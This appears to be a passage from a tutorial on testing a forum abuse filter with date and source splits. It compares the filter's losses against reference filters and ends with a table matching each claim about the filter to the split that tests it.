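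The later date lowers the score by 0.10 on the cycling forum but by only 0.04 on the other forum. Perhaps cyclists picked up slang in 2025 that the other forum's members never used. Running a date split and a source split separately would have missed this difference.

Some of these differences may arise because one set is harder than another for any filter. To check, the engineers can train a reference filter for each set on an equal number of other messages from that set's forum and year.

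| Test set | Forum's filter | Reference filter | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own forum, 2024 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Own forum, 2025 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Cycling forum, 2024 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Cycling forum, 2025 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.11 |

Of the 0.08 fall between the two forums in 2024, 0.05 came from harder messages and 0.03 came from the filter not having been trained on the second forum. The combined loss (0.11) is still much larger than the sum of the two separate losses (0.06), so differences in difficulty don't explain the extra loss.

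This design also has weaknesses. If the base model's training data ran through 2024, it might include messages from the left column, and the resulting advantage would look like an effect of time. The same spammers may post on both forums, making the cycling forum less new than it seems. One cycling forum also may not represent all the forums that might buy the filter, so the engineers should repeat the test with several others if they can get the data. They can use the same four-set design to study a new type of abuse by replacing the two forums with familiar and withheld types.

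### Matching the split to the claim

The forum could make several claims about its filter, and each needs a different test.

| Claim | Split that tests it | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| It will work for current members next year | One cut date for all messages, with members on both sides | Test on several later periods |
| It will work for unfamiliar members next year | A date split, with some accounts kept out of training | Choose the accounts at random, and test newcomers separately if they differ |
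| It works on other forums | Withhold whole forums, one at a time | Remove messages copied between forums |
| It will work on other forums next year | Test on later messages from withheld forums | Don't add up separate losses for time and source |
| It recognises new kinds of abuse | Withhold whole families of abuse | Include harmless messages that resemble them |
| It rarely blocks harmless messages on a sensitive topic | Test on harmless messages on that topic from withheld sources | Use enough of them to measure false alarms |
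| It copes with unfamiliar data better than a rival filter | Test both on sources that neither has trained on | Check the rival's training data as well |
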